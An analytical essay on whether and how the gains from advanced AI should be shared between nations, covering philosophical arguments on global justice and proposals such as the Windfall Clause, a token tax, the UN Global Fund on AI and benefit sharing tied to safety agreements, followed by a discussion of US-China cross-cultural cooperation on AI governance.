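A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument is that it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and that luckier people should help correct this. Access to technology strongly affects people's chances in life, so sharing technology is one way to help.

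The philosopher Simon Caney offers a similar argument for global equality. He imagines two people who have the same talents and needs and work equally hard, but live in societies that have never had any contact. One is rich only because she was born in a rich society. Caney sees no reason why she is entitled to more.

This argument covers everyone and all advanced technologies, and it has no upper limit. By this argument, the tenfold growth in the example would be wrong even if nobody in the poor country went hungry or had anything to fear from the leading country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that many people think the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that this creates a duty to act. The Atlantis example partly supports that view.

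Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the duty should involve technology rather than money because technology has an unusually large effect on living standards, and because rich countries are not transferring enough money to make chances in life fair.

### Knowledge that others built

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fourth argument is that every invention draws on knowledge accumulated over many generations. Modern computing, for example, relies on systems of logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago. Scientists can draw on this knowledge because others contributed, so those who benefit should contribute in turn. Publishing research is one way to contribute, but some AI research may be too dangerous to publish. Developers could instead provide safe services, or put some of their profits into education and health.

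People alive today contribute too. Miners dig up the metals, teachers train future engineers, and taxpayers fund universities and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and they doubt that wages and other payments already compensate everyone fairly.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people don't have to pay for a public good merely because they benefit from it. If a neighbour plays music that you enjoy, you don't owe him for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers differ from this passive listener because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and use it to build commercial products.

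They concede that it is harder to show that everyone has contributed, including young children and people on remote islands. Arguing that literally everyone has a claim might also require the premise that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common. Since nobody can measure each person's contribution, they think the best practical answer is to spread the benefits to all.

This argument fits AI especially well, since millions of people wrote the text that developers use to train models. But if larger contributors deserve larger returns, the argument may justify the least help for the people who need it most. English speakers have put far more text online than speakers of small African languages, so payment by contribution would favour countries that are already rich.

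### An unfair world economy

Many philosophers think a country's economic system must treat people fairly because it requires them to cooperate, forces them to obey its rules and shapes their lives in ways they did not choose. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's fifth argument is that the world economy now does all three too. They consider it unjust, partly because trade and investment rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. People who benefit from the system or have the power to improve it should help to put this right, including leading AI developers, who both benefit from it and have that power.

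Nearly everyone takes part in the world economy, so this claim is close to universal. How much it requires depends on which principle of fairness applies. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequality within a country is fair only if it benefits the worst-off group. Rawls did not apply the principle between countries, but some of his followers do.

In the example, if the two countries had equal populations, the leader could double the poor country's income again by giving it $4,000 per person. The leader's income would still have grown 9.95-fold. The difference principle would require this transfer unless it discouraged so much growth that the poor country ended up worse off. The United States has roughly one person for every 16 in low- and middle-income countries outside China. At that ratio, giving $4,000 per recipient would take about 8.5% of the leader's income.

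Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how strict global principles should be, and that governments may have more responsibility than developers. A critic could also say that the right response to an unfair trade rule is to change it, not to share AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when governments do not act, responsibility spreads to others who can help.

### How much the claim would require

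Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think their case is stronger because it rests on more than one argument. Someone who rejects the duty to correct bad luck might still think developers should give something back for the knowledge they use.

The claim that everyone should get something significant from AI allows a very unequal result. If AI doubled a poor country's income, its people would benefit materially, and that might satisfy the claim even if the leading country grew ten times richer. Ordinary sales can also satisfy the claim if the price doesn't keep many people from using the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone would do enough for transformative AI. Their arguments count strongly against a country or company keeping all the gains, but don't establish how much it may keep.

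### Special duties to fellow citizens

Most people expect their government to put its own citizens first. Thomas Nagel gives a well-known defence of this in his 2005 essay *The Problem of Global Justice* (translated as *El problema de la justicia global*, 2015). He argues that a state forces its citizens to obey its laws but also makes those laws in their name. Citizens therefore share responsibility for the system and can demand a justification if it leaves some of them worse off through bad luck.

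Nagel thinks a country owes foreigners only respect for their basic rights, because although its immigration rules can change their lives, it does not ask them to accept those rules as their own. He thinks this holds even when countries trade. He buys a computer that someone in the Philippines assembled, but he regards the trade agreements that connect them as bargains between governments. By this reasoning, Americans could demand a fair share of the profits from American AI, but Filipinos could not.

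If even the poorest countries reached a decent minimum standard of living, Nagel's view would give no reason for further redistribution between countries. He admits that this is very convenient for people in rich countries, but says that does not make it false. He finds the question difficult and considers his view only probably correct. Other philosophers, including David Miller, base special duties on shared nationality instead of shared laws.

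One objection is that people in a dictatorship have little responsibility for its laws, so Nagel's argument seems to give them a weaker claim to equality than citizens of a democracy. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of class notes from Pomona College, calls this a perverse result. Nagel answers a similar question about colonies by saying that a government acts in people's name, in a broad sense, if it expects them to accept its laws as legitimate. But the more broadly he reads "in people's name", the harder it becomes to exclude foreigners who must follow international rules.

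Critics also deny that coercion stops at the border. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that countries cannot realistically refuse to obey the World Trade Organization, since leaving would cut them off from world markets. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points to border controls, through which states use force against non-citizens. Abizadeh also argues that shared institutions may be a way to achieve justice rather than a condition for justice to apply. In that case, the lack of global institutions would be a reason to build them.

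For AI, much may depend on rules against copying. When the US government asks other governments to stop their companies from copying American models, it is asking foreigners to follow rules that mainly benefit Americans. Nagel's critics could say that Americans therefore owe those foreigners terms they could reasonably accept. Nagel would probably reply that their governments can bargain over the terms. That reply is more convincing for China than for Malawi, which has little to bargain with.

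### The claims of people who did the work

Developers and investors can argue that they took the risk and did the work, while most people did neither. Suppose an AI project costs $100 billion and has a one-in-four chance of success. Investors would need to earn $400 billion from a success to break even on average. Without the prospect of earning that much, they would have no financial reason to begin, even though a return of four times the cost may look excessive afterwards.

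Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors deserve a fair return and that larger contributors may deserve more. Article 27 also protects authors' material interests. But they note that luck plays a part in discovery, as when penicillin turned up in a stray Petri dish. They also deny that doing the work gives someone an exclusive right to the benefits. Such a right would forbid everyone else from using the invention, and it is hard to explain why one person's work should impose that duty on billions of others.

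Incentives matter morally as well as economically, because if sharing the gains discouraged invention, poor people could lose more from slower progress than they received. For example, they might be promised a generous share of a malaria vaccine that nobody then develops.

The seriousness of this problem depends on the size of the share. If a successful project earned $2 trillion, a government could take half and still leave investors with an average of $250 billion for each $100 billion they risked. If success brought in only $500 billion, taking half would leave them an average of $62.5 billion, and they would stay away. The need for incentives is therefore a good reason to limit the share, especially for risky projects, but not to reject sharing.

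Some egalitarians go further and blame talented people who could do the work for less but refuse to. They may be right that this is selfish, but a government that cannot force people to invent still has to offer enough to persuade them.

### Duties that remain on the narrower view

Nagel rejects a duty to make the world more equal, but he accepts several other duties to foreigners. His essay does not discuss AI, so the right-hand column gives only possible applications.

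| Duty that Nagel accepts | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|
| Help people in extreme need if this requires no serious sacrifice | Provide AI tools for treating deadly diseases where clinics can use them |
| Respect basic human rights | Never use AI to attack or enslave people abroad |
| Avoid helping to keep unjust regimes in power | Refuse to sell surveillance systems to a government that persecutes its critics |
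| Let poor countries compete in trade | Stop subsidising AI-run farms that drive poor countries' farmers out of business |

The duty not to harm others might require much more than this. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries already harm the poor by maintaining rules that let whoever controls a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. This rewards dictators and helps keep their people poor. If he is right, sharing wealth would partly be compensation for harm, and even people who reject a general duty to share usually support such compensation. His critics reply that it is hard to know how poor countries would fare under other rules, and therefore how much harm the current rules do.

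If AI-run factories in America put Bangladeshi garment workers out of work, the workers would be worse off, but companies don't usually wrong their rivals by making a cheaper shirt. The case would be different if America had also used its power to stop Bangladesh from buying the same machines.

Nagel thinks the best way to make trade more humane is to let poor countries benefit from their cheap labour. If robots could do the same work for less, opening markets to labour-intensive goods would help those countries much less. Leading nations that accepted only his narrower duties would then have to rely more on direct help for people in extreme need. Private charities can provide some of it, but Nagel argues that larger-scale help needs international institutions that governments fund and support.

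## How AI's gains could be shared: computing power, access and money

A leading nation could share AI's gains by sending a poorer country chips, letting people there use a model cheaply, or giving it money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly divides benefit sharing into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds.

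People support sharing AI's gains for different reasons. A development agency may want faster growth in poor countries. The Kenyan government may care more about self-determination, meaning the ability to build, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The US or Chinese government may want allies, customers or fewer rivals in a dangerous AI race. Money is best for growth, because recipients can spend it on whatever they lack most, while chips and training contribute more to self-determination. Cheap access to an American or Chinese model can help growth, but it also gives the supplying country more influence.

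### Computing power, data and skills

Rich governments, charities or cloud companies could pay for computing power for developers in poorer countries. They could, for example, fund a shared pool together, as European countries do with the particle physics laboratory CERN. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of graphics processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

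Countries could cut the cost of computing power considerably by sharing data centres. An hour of chip use costs four times as much in a data centre that is busy 20% of the time as in one that is busy 80% of the time. Four small countries that could each fill 20% of a data centre's time would pay the lower price if they shared one, provided they did not all need it at once. But the country that hosted it could cut the others off.

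Chips are also of little use without engineers, data and reliable power. If a donor delivered $300 million of chips with a four-year life, and the host needed two years to connect the power and train staff, the chips would sit idle for half their useful life. People trained at a donor's expense may also move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel again stressed the need for expertise and relevant data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

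Donors can avoid funding data centres that sit idle by paying for cloud computing time instead, because they can move unused hours to another country. But they can also stop paying at any time, so the recipient gains less independence than it would from owning the chips.

Data is cheaper to share than computing power. One proposal is to create public data trusts, which would license data to AI developers for a percentage of what they earned from it. Hausa speakers in Nigeria, for instance, could pool recordings of their language and collect a fee from every company that trained on them. Developers can also publish their training methods, but most companies treat the details as trade secrets, and other people would still need chips and data to use the methods.

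Computing power is the riskiest of these resources to share, because a cluster that trains a crop model could also train one that helps design weapons. A cloud company could check what kind of work its customers were doing, and future chips might have built-in controls, though Dennis and colleagues say such controls need much more research. Either measure would also limit the freedom that sharing computing power is meant to give recipients.

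### Access to finished models

Sharing access to a finished model is usually faster than sharing chips. The developer can lower its prices, or a government or charity can pay part of the price. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, or at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country.

A company can sometimes make more money by charging less in poor countries. Suppose each subscription costs $3 a month to provide. In a poor country, 10,000 people would pay $20 and 200,000 would pay $5. The company would make a monthly profit of $170,000 at the higher price and $400,000 at the lower one. But if customers in rich countries who would otherwise pay $20 disguised their location to get the $5 price, the company would earn $15 less from each. About 15,300 such customers would wipe out the extra profit.

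Where sales of an AI tool would not cover its cost at any price, someone else has to pay. Donors already subsidise vaccines for poorer countries through Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and could do the same for AI. They could also promise to buy a tool before it exists. If donors guaranteed $5 for each of the first two million patients screened by a tuberculosis tool in a minor language, a developer would know that a working product could earn $10 million, and the donors would pay nothing if nobody built one.

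Leading nations have a commercial reason to subsidise access. The Export-Import Bank of the United States lends to foreign buyers of American goods, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could finance much more AI. It authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023, which is very little for so large an industry. Such loans may help borrowers grow, but they also tie them to American suppliers.

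Access can also go mainly to people who are already well off, as the benefits of Claude do in Tanzania. A subsidy for clinics or schools would be easier to direct to poorer people than a general subsidy.

The hardest problem is that safety conflicts with independence. The control that lets a developer block dangerous requests also lets it cut off foreign users, as the US government ordered in June 2026. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both powers, so nobody can withdraw the model from a hospital in Malawi or from a terrorist group.

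One compromise is to give away narrow tools and keep the most capable general models on monitored servers. A country could own its software for detecting crop disease but rent access to a model that might help someone design a virus. This works only as long as narrow tools are enough. If economies come to depend on the most capable models, recipients will need the systems that leading countries are least willing to release.

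Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing access is necessary. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. Subsidising access that will be almost free next year is a poor use of aid. The case for subsidies is stronger for tools that companies have no commercial reason to make, and for the electricity and internet connections people need to use any model.

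### Money, and who receives it

Money is the most flexible thing to share. A country can use it to buy chips or AI subscriptions, but also to build roads or pay nurses. Companies could give away part of their profits, or governments in leading nations could tax those profits and increase foreign aid. The second option needs no new institutions, but in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid.

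A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and pass on the dividends. It would first need to raise $200 billion to buy 1% of companies worth $20 trillion. With dividends of 2%, it would then have $4 billion a year to distribute, or $40 billion if the companies' value and dividends rose tenfold. The payments would therefore grow as AI became more disruptive, which makes the fund a kind of insurance.

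Elites could capture large transfers to governments. A ruling family, for example, could keep the money or spend it on the army and the capital city. Even an honest government might have less reason to look after its citizens if most of its income came from abroad. Irwin and colleagues compare governments that rely on AI revenue with those that rely on oil, which have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on taxing their work.

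A donor can bypass the government by paying people directly, for example through mobile money accounts. This makes theft by officials harder, but it can miss people without phones. A foreign company that paid every adult in a country would also have a great deal of influence there. Donors also have to choose between paying everyone the same amount, which is simple and hard to manipulate, and targeting the poorest, which does more good per dollar but requires identifying them.

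### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that AI companies should promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Under this Windfall Clause, a company would owe nothing on ordinary profits, but would pay a higher rate as its profits grew as a share of world output, like the bands of an income tax.

Under the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company would give none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

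World output is about $110 trillion a year, so a company with profits equal to 2% of that would earn $2.2 trillion. It would give nothing from the first $110 billion, 1% of the next $990 billion ($9.9 billion) and 20% of the remaining $1.1 trillion ($220 billion). The total would be about $230 billion, or a little over a tenth of its profits. If this were divided equally among the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, each would get about $43 a year.

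| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Amount given away | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $110 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.5% | $550 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.81 |
| 1% | $1.1 trillion | $9.9 billion | $1.83 |
| 2% | $2.2 trillion | $230 billion | $43 |
| 5% | $5.5 trillion | $890 billion | $165 |
| 10% | $11 trillion | $1.99 trillion | $368 |

Average income in these countries is about $4,200, so $43 would raise it by 1%. The same $230 billion would make far more difference if it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. Each would get about $330 a year, or 90 cents a day, against a poverty line of $3 a day. But at any of these levels, the clause would do little to close a gap as large as the one in Latham-Proença's central scenario.

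The amount donated also depends on how many companies share the profits. If 20 companies each earned 0.1% of world output, their combined profits would be the same $2.2 trillion, but they would donate nothing. Competition might make up for this by lowering prices. But if the 20 companies kept prices high, poor countries would get neither donations nor lower prices.

A company might sign because the promise costs little today. If it sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning 2% of world output, the expected cost is $2.3 billion a year, and its reputation improves immediately. The clause's weakness is that the company would owe the full $230 billion only after becoming enormously rich and powerful, when its shareholders would gain the most from escaping the promise. A legally binding contract would help, but directors' legal duties to shareholders could make a very large donation hard to defend.

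OpenAI's history shows that a company's commitment to share its profits may not last. It initially capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit organisation. By early 2025, according to reports that Dennis and colleagues cite, it was planning to abandon this model to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets it weigh a public purpose against its investors' interests but does not oblige it to share its profits.

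### Taxing tokens where people use them

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would be mandatory. A company would owe it where it bills the user, so the company could not avoid it by moving its servers or recording its profits in a country with lower taxes.

The company could still lie about how many tokens it sold. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and software can often divide the same text in several ways. Some models also produce long chains of reasoning that the user never sees. A dishonest company could charge customers for all of these tokens and report fewer to the tax office.

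Irwin and colleagues suggest three stages of checks. First, the cloud company that runs the model would keep its own record of tokens, which the tax office could compare with the developer's figures. If this failed, the tax office would tax the average number of tokens such a model uses. A developer that reported 500 tokens for a task that normally takes 800 would pay tax on 800. The averages would have to differ by language, since the same sentence can take more tokens in some languages than in others. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model.

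The first two methods do not yet work reliably, so for now enforcement would depend on inspecting the model. A small country would struggle to make an American company allow this. The first check is also weaker if one company both develops the model and runs the cloud, as Google does, because the tax office would be comparing two sets of records from the same company. Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable compared with other taxes on automation, but that rating seems to reflect what they hope researchers will achieve.

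A business can also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, since nobody bills it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips to find such businesses. It might detect large data centres, but it would be much less useful for finding businesses that run small models on ordinary computers.

The revenue would be lowest where people most need it. If a million people in a country of 20 million each spent $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $2 million, or 10 cents per citizen. A bank that replaced its clerks with a foreign AI service would pay no tax, because business use is exempt. If suppliers passed the whole tax on to local users, the government would gain revenue, but none of it would come from abroad.

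Irwin and colleagues would tax only companies with revenue above a certain level, and might delay the tax until AI profits were very large. The United States could still object. When European countries taxed digital services, most of which American companies supplied, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, especially if it included a market as large as the European Union.

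An alternative is to tax the calculations that chips perform. Auditors could measure these more easily, but halving the number of calculations a model needs would halve the tax, even if the model replaced just as many workers. Countries with data centres would probably collect most of the money, so the tax would do little to share AI's gains with countries that have none.

### The proposed Global Fund on AI

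UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund would help developing countries obtain skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". In the speech, published by the United Nations, he said the $3 billion target was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

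The fund is small for the task, at about 56 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together invest as much as the whole fund about every day and a half. If the fund spent everything on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000 of them. These would provide less than a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, and no money would be left for electricity or staff. The fund could do much more by training people and adapting existing models.

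Contributions would be voluntary. In the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI training and equipment, taking into account an earlier recommendation for a global fund. They did not commit themselves to pay for one. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several of the resulting ideas:

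- **Bonds.** Investors would lend money now and donors would repay it later. If donors pledged $100 million a year for ten years, the fund could raise about $811 million at once at an interest rate of 4%. This would speed up spending without increasing what donors gave.
- **Debt forgiveness.** A lender would cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent the money on AI skills or equipment instead. A government that owed $50 million could train engineers with it, though it might have preferred to build clinics.
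- **Payment by results.** The fund would release money when a project met agreed targets. This discourages waste, but countries that already have capable ministries would find the targets easiest to meet.

In July 2026, Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for the fund "soon". Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report, says he asked governments to support the fund but mentions no pledges. The fund therefore had a target and a list of ways to raise money, but no announced donors.

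A regional scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, has got further. The African Development Bank and UNDP began putting it into practice in October, starting with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026) in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. A regional bank has an advantage over a new global fund because it already has staff, borrowers and lending procedures.

### Gains in exchange for a safety agreement

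Countries that lead in AI might share more if they got something in return. In strategic benefit sharing, a leading country offers gains from AI to countries that join a safety agreement. Members might have to inspect large training runs, protect model weights from theft and stop dangerous systems from spreading. Dennis and colleagues compare this approach to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

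The offer could make a race less tempting. Suppose a follower expects its own risky project to bring in $80 billion a year on average. If the leader offers $200 billion a year to abandon it, and the follower fully trusts the offer, the follower can get more money by accepting, and the leader can spend longer on safety without fear of being overtaken.

Sharing some kinds of technology could intensify the AI race. A country three years behind the leader may see no point in racing, but if the leader gives it technology that reduces the gap to six months, it may decide to try. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which this happens. Money or medical tools are safer to offer than the means of building a leading model, though a government could use the money to buy chips.

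A rival such as China would probably ask for more than money to stop developing the most advanced AI, because it would then have to trust the United States with systems that might threaten its security. It could reasonably demand some control, such as a vote on which systems the United States builds or the right to inspect them. Giving up that much power would be harder for the United States than paying compensation, and American officials have shown little interest in doing so. In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

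Smaller countries, by contrast, may have too little to offer. Few of them could build a dangerous model in the near future, so a leading AI country gains less from their promise not to. Their support still has some value in enforcing export controls and preventing criminals from moving to countries without rules. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India might have more bargaining power because it is a very large market for American AI companies. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that otherwise sharing will become another contest for influence between the United States and China and leave poorer countries as dependent as before.

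A leader could also create a shortage and then offer to relieve it. It might ban exports of a model that companies would otherwise have sold abroad, then lift the ban for countries that signed an agreement. This would look like sharing, but those countries would only regain what they could have bought before. To judge such an offer, a country has to compare it with what it would have had if there had been neither a ban nor an agreement.

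### Why a leader would keep its promise

An AI leader's promise to share the gains is least reliable after it has succeeded, which is when the promise matters most. Until then, the leader needs partners to supply chips, enforce controls and stay out of the race, but afterwards it may no longer need any of them.

In the earlier example, the leader saves $200 billion a year by breaking its promise. If its partners could respond by closing their markets and withholding machines, and this cost the leader $300 billion a year, it would do better to keep paying. But if the leader had used AI to learn to make those machines itself, the partners' response might cost it only $50 billion a year, and it could profit by no longer paying.

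The follower can foresee this. Its own project is worth $80 billion a year, so it should accept the offer of $200 billion only if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep paying is above 40%. If it expects the leader to stop paying after gaining a decisive advantage, it may refuse, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement they could both trust.

Followers have historical reasons to doubt that AI's gains will be shared. Besides the missed targets for foreign aid, Wiaterek and Snoeij point to agreements on genetic resources. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research in rich countries but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics.

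The most dependable solution is for the leader to provide benefits early, in forms it cannot easily take back, such as a power line, an engineer's training or a downloaded model. But the follower could accept these and restart its own project, so the leader would want some way to punish it for doing so. Exchanging benefits and concessions in small steps reduces the risk for both sides, because either could cheat the other out of only one step. For example, the leader might pay $20 billion when the follower opened one data centre to inspectors, and another $20 billion when it opened the next. This stops working if a single breakthrough gives the leader everything it wants before the steps are complete.

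The leader could also deposit assets with a neutral country, which would hand them to the partners if the leader broke its promise. A fixed sum would deter the leader less if AI made it much richer. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of the American economy today, but would be 0.3% if the economy grew tenfold. Shares in AI companies would work better, since they would probably gain value as the leader succeeded. But a government that no longer feared retaliation could change the law and cancel foreigners' shares.

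Partners are safer if the leader still needs them. The Netherlands can bargain while ASML has no serious competitor, and a country that hosts many of the leader's data centres could threaten to shut them down. Poor countries would benefit from this bargaining power if they joined a coalition with countries that had it, but they would have to make sure their richer partners did not settle for a deal that covered only themselves.

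Treaties and domestic laws can make a promise harder to break, because a later government has to repeal them openly. They are most useful against a gradual loss of interest, such as when a new president would rather cut taxes than send money abroad. They would protect less against a government or company that courts and voters could no longer control.

Some sharing would benefit the leading country even if it needed no partners. A pandemic that starts in a country without good disease monitoring can reach the leader within days, and hackers can attack from computers anywhere. The United States already shares data on satellite positions with China because a collision could harm both. Promises to share disease detection and computer defences are therefore more credible than promises to share income. Sharing these protections could prevent great harm, but it would not make poor countries much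 richer.

### The proposals compared

The entries in the table are rough judgements, and much would depend on how each proposal was carried out.

| Proposal | Cost, and who pays | Speed | Security risk | Dependence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional computing pools | High; mainly donors | Years | Moderate, if operators monitor use | On the host country and foreign chipmakers |
| Cheaper access to hosted models | Low to moderate; developers or donors | Weeks or months | Low to moderate, since developers can block misuse | High, since suppliers can cut off access |
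| Open-weight models | High to train, low to copy; developers | Immediate where people have computers | High for the most capable models, because nobody can recall them | Low, except for chips and new models |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing until profits are extreme, then possibly hundreds of billions; companies | Unknown | Low | On companies that keep their word |
| Token tax | Depends on use; suppliers and their customers | Years, because reliable audits don't exist | Low | On foreign companies' records |
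| Global Fund on AI | $3 billion; voluntary donors | Months or years after donors pay | Low for training, higher for chips | On donors |
| Sharing in return for safety | Possibly very high; leading nations | Slow to negotiate | Could fall if members comply, or rise if technology spreads | High, unless leaders pay early or share control |

Open-weight models and cheap or free access to hosted ones already exist, mostly because companies find them profitable. The Windfall Clause, token taxes and a global deal to share AI's gains in return for safety commitments are still only proposals. The Global Fund and the regional pools proposed in Barbados have official backers but still need money.

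Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with internet connections, other digital infrastructure, and narrow AI tools for health, farming and public services. These carry little security risk, and donors could pay for them now without waiting for the United States and China to reach an agreement.

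## Whether rival powers and different cultures can cooperate

The largest plans for sharing AI's gains require the United States and China to trust each other, or at least to verify each other's promises. Some people doubt they can, arguing that Americans put the individual first while Chinese tradition puts the community first, so the two countries will want different things from AI. Others think the two governments understand each other well enough but have conflicting interests. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because scholars and translators can clear up misunderstandings but not conflicts of interest.

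### Misunderstandings between China and the West

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust, relative to deep conflicts of value. They wrote the paper in Cambridge and Beijing after a workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese universities. They accept that some disagreements are real, such as over the relationship between the individual and the state.

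Their clearest example is the mistranslation of a 2017 Chinese government plan for China to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that China would dominate the AI industries by 2030 and that its government had said so.

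Many people in the West also assume that China cares little about data privacy, but in November 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that broke privacy standards. Chinese commentators often treat the West as if it were all like the United States and overlook how much American and European privacy laws differ. The app bans are only a partial answer to Western critics, because they restrain companies, while many of those critics worry more about surveillance by the state.

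China's social credit system is a patchwork of schemes, though Western journalists have also described it as a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. Financial institutions give most of the scores, and some of the measures target fraud and corruption in local government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues still see reasons for concern about the system, but they think critics should know how it works before they debate it.

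These mistakes are more common on the Western side because many Chinese researchers read English, while few Western researchers read Chinese. Even basic numbers can be wrong. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been off by a factor of ten.

### Agreeing on practice but not on principle

Countries can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, and Rawls called a similar idea an overlapping consensus. Suppose a government uses AI to decide who gets welfare payments. A European lawyer might want a human official to review each refusal because the applicant has individual rights, while a Confucian scholar might want the same review because a wrong refusal harms a family and its community. They could agree on a rule requiring the review without settling their philosophical dispute.

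ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite human rights as a real example of agreement between people with different beliefs. Buddhism and most Western philosophies have very different views of the individual's place in the universe, but followers of both have found reasons to support the same rights.

Critics object that such agreements can be too vague to mean anything. Nearly every government will sign a statement that AI should be fair, partly because each can decide for itself what "fair" means. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger if several traditions support it for their own reasons. That seems right for a specific rule, such as the one on welfare payments, but not for a statement as general as "AI should be fair".

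The treaty banning nuclear weapons, another of their examples of countries agreeing without a shared philosophy, shows a limit to the argument. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined it, and the countries that signed had little to give up.

### What they recommend

The paper's recommendations are for universities and researchers, who can often talk when their governments cannot:

- study together where the world needs common rules for AI and where countries should differ
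- publish high-quality translations of important papers and policy documents
- move major AI conferences between continents, so that the same people do not always face the cost of travel and the risk of a refused visa
- set up joint programmes and exchanges for young researchers.

These steps take few resources and have some precedent. American and Soviet scientists kept meeting throughout the Cold War, and arms control experts helped the two governments reach a common understanding of the nuclear danger. Scientists also helped coordinate efforts to protect the ozone layer. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a military AI project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

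We may not learn much about governments from the Google case. A company that depends on scarce engineers has to listen to them, but an army can usually find another supplier. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that power and political tension are serious barriers but leave a full analysis of them to others.

### What a focus on three regions leaves out

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues concentrate on North America, Europe and East Asia because these regions lead in AI technology and in the debate about its ethics. When they wrote, 22 of the 28 countries on the main international committee for AI standards were from these regions.

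ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues treat poorer countries mainly as a subject for later work. They warn that without "careful global stewardship", advanced AI could lead to "unprecedented inequalities in wealth and power" between leading and lagging nations. They say that leading nations have a responsibility to include the others, and that local experts should guide the use of AI in developing countries. But they do not explain how to share the wealth or the power.

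This gap is serious because an agreement between the leading AI powers could leave everyone else worse off. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop publishing the weights of their best models. That might make both countries safer, but a hospital in Kenya that relied on open-weight models would have to rent a service that a foreign government could switch off. The hope in the paper that understanding between the "AI superpowers" would help the whole world is reasonable for safety but much less certain for fairness.

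Okolo and Raji argue that developing countries need to help write agreements from the start instead of signing them afterwards. To do that, these countries need expertise as well as an invitation. Cui Shoujun, a Chinese professor of international relations, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that a country which has never trained a large model cannot judge what a proposed technical standard would mean for it. He added that companies and think tanks in a few countries often settle the agenda before formal talks begin.

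### How similar the principles are

Comparisons of AI principles suggest that cultural differences do not divide countries very deeply, at least on paper. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 include privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and fairness. An alliance of Chinese companies and research institutes does not want AI to make disadvantaged people worse off. Similarly, the Biden White House asked developers, in a draft AI Bill of Rights, to protect people from discrimination by algorithms.

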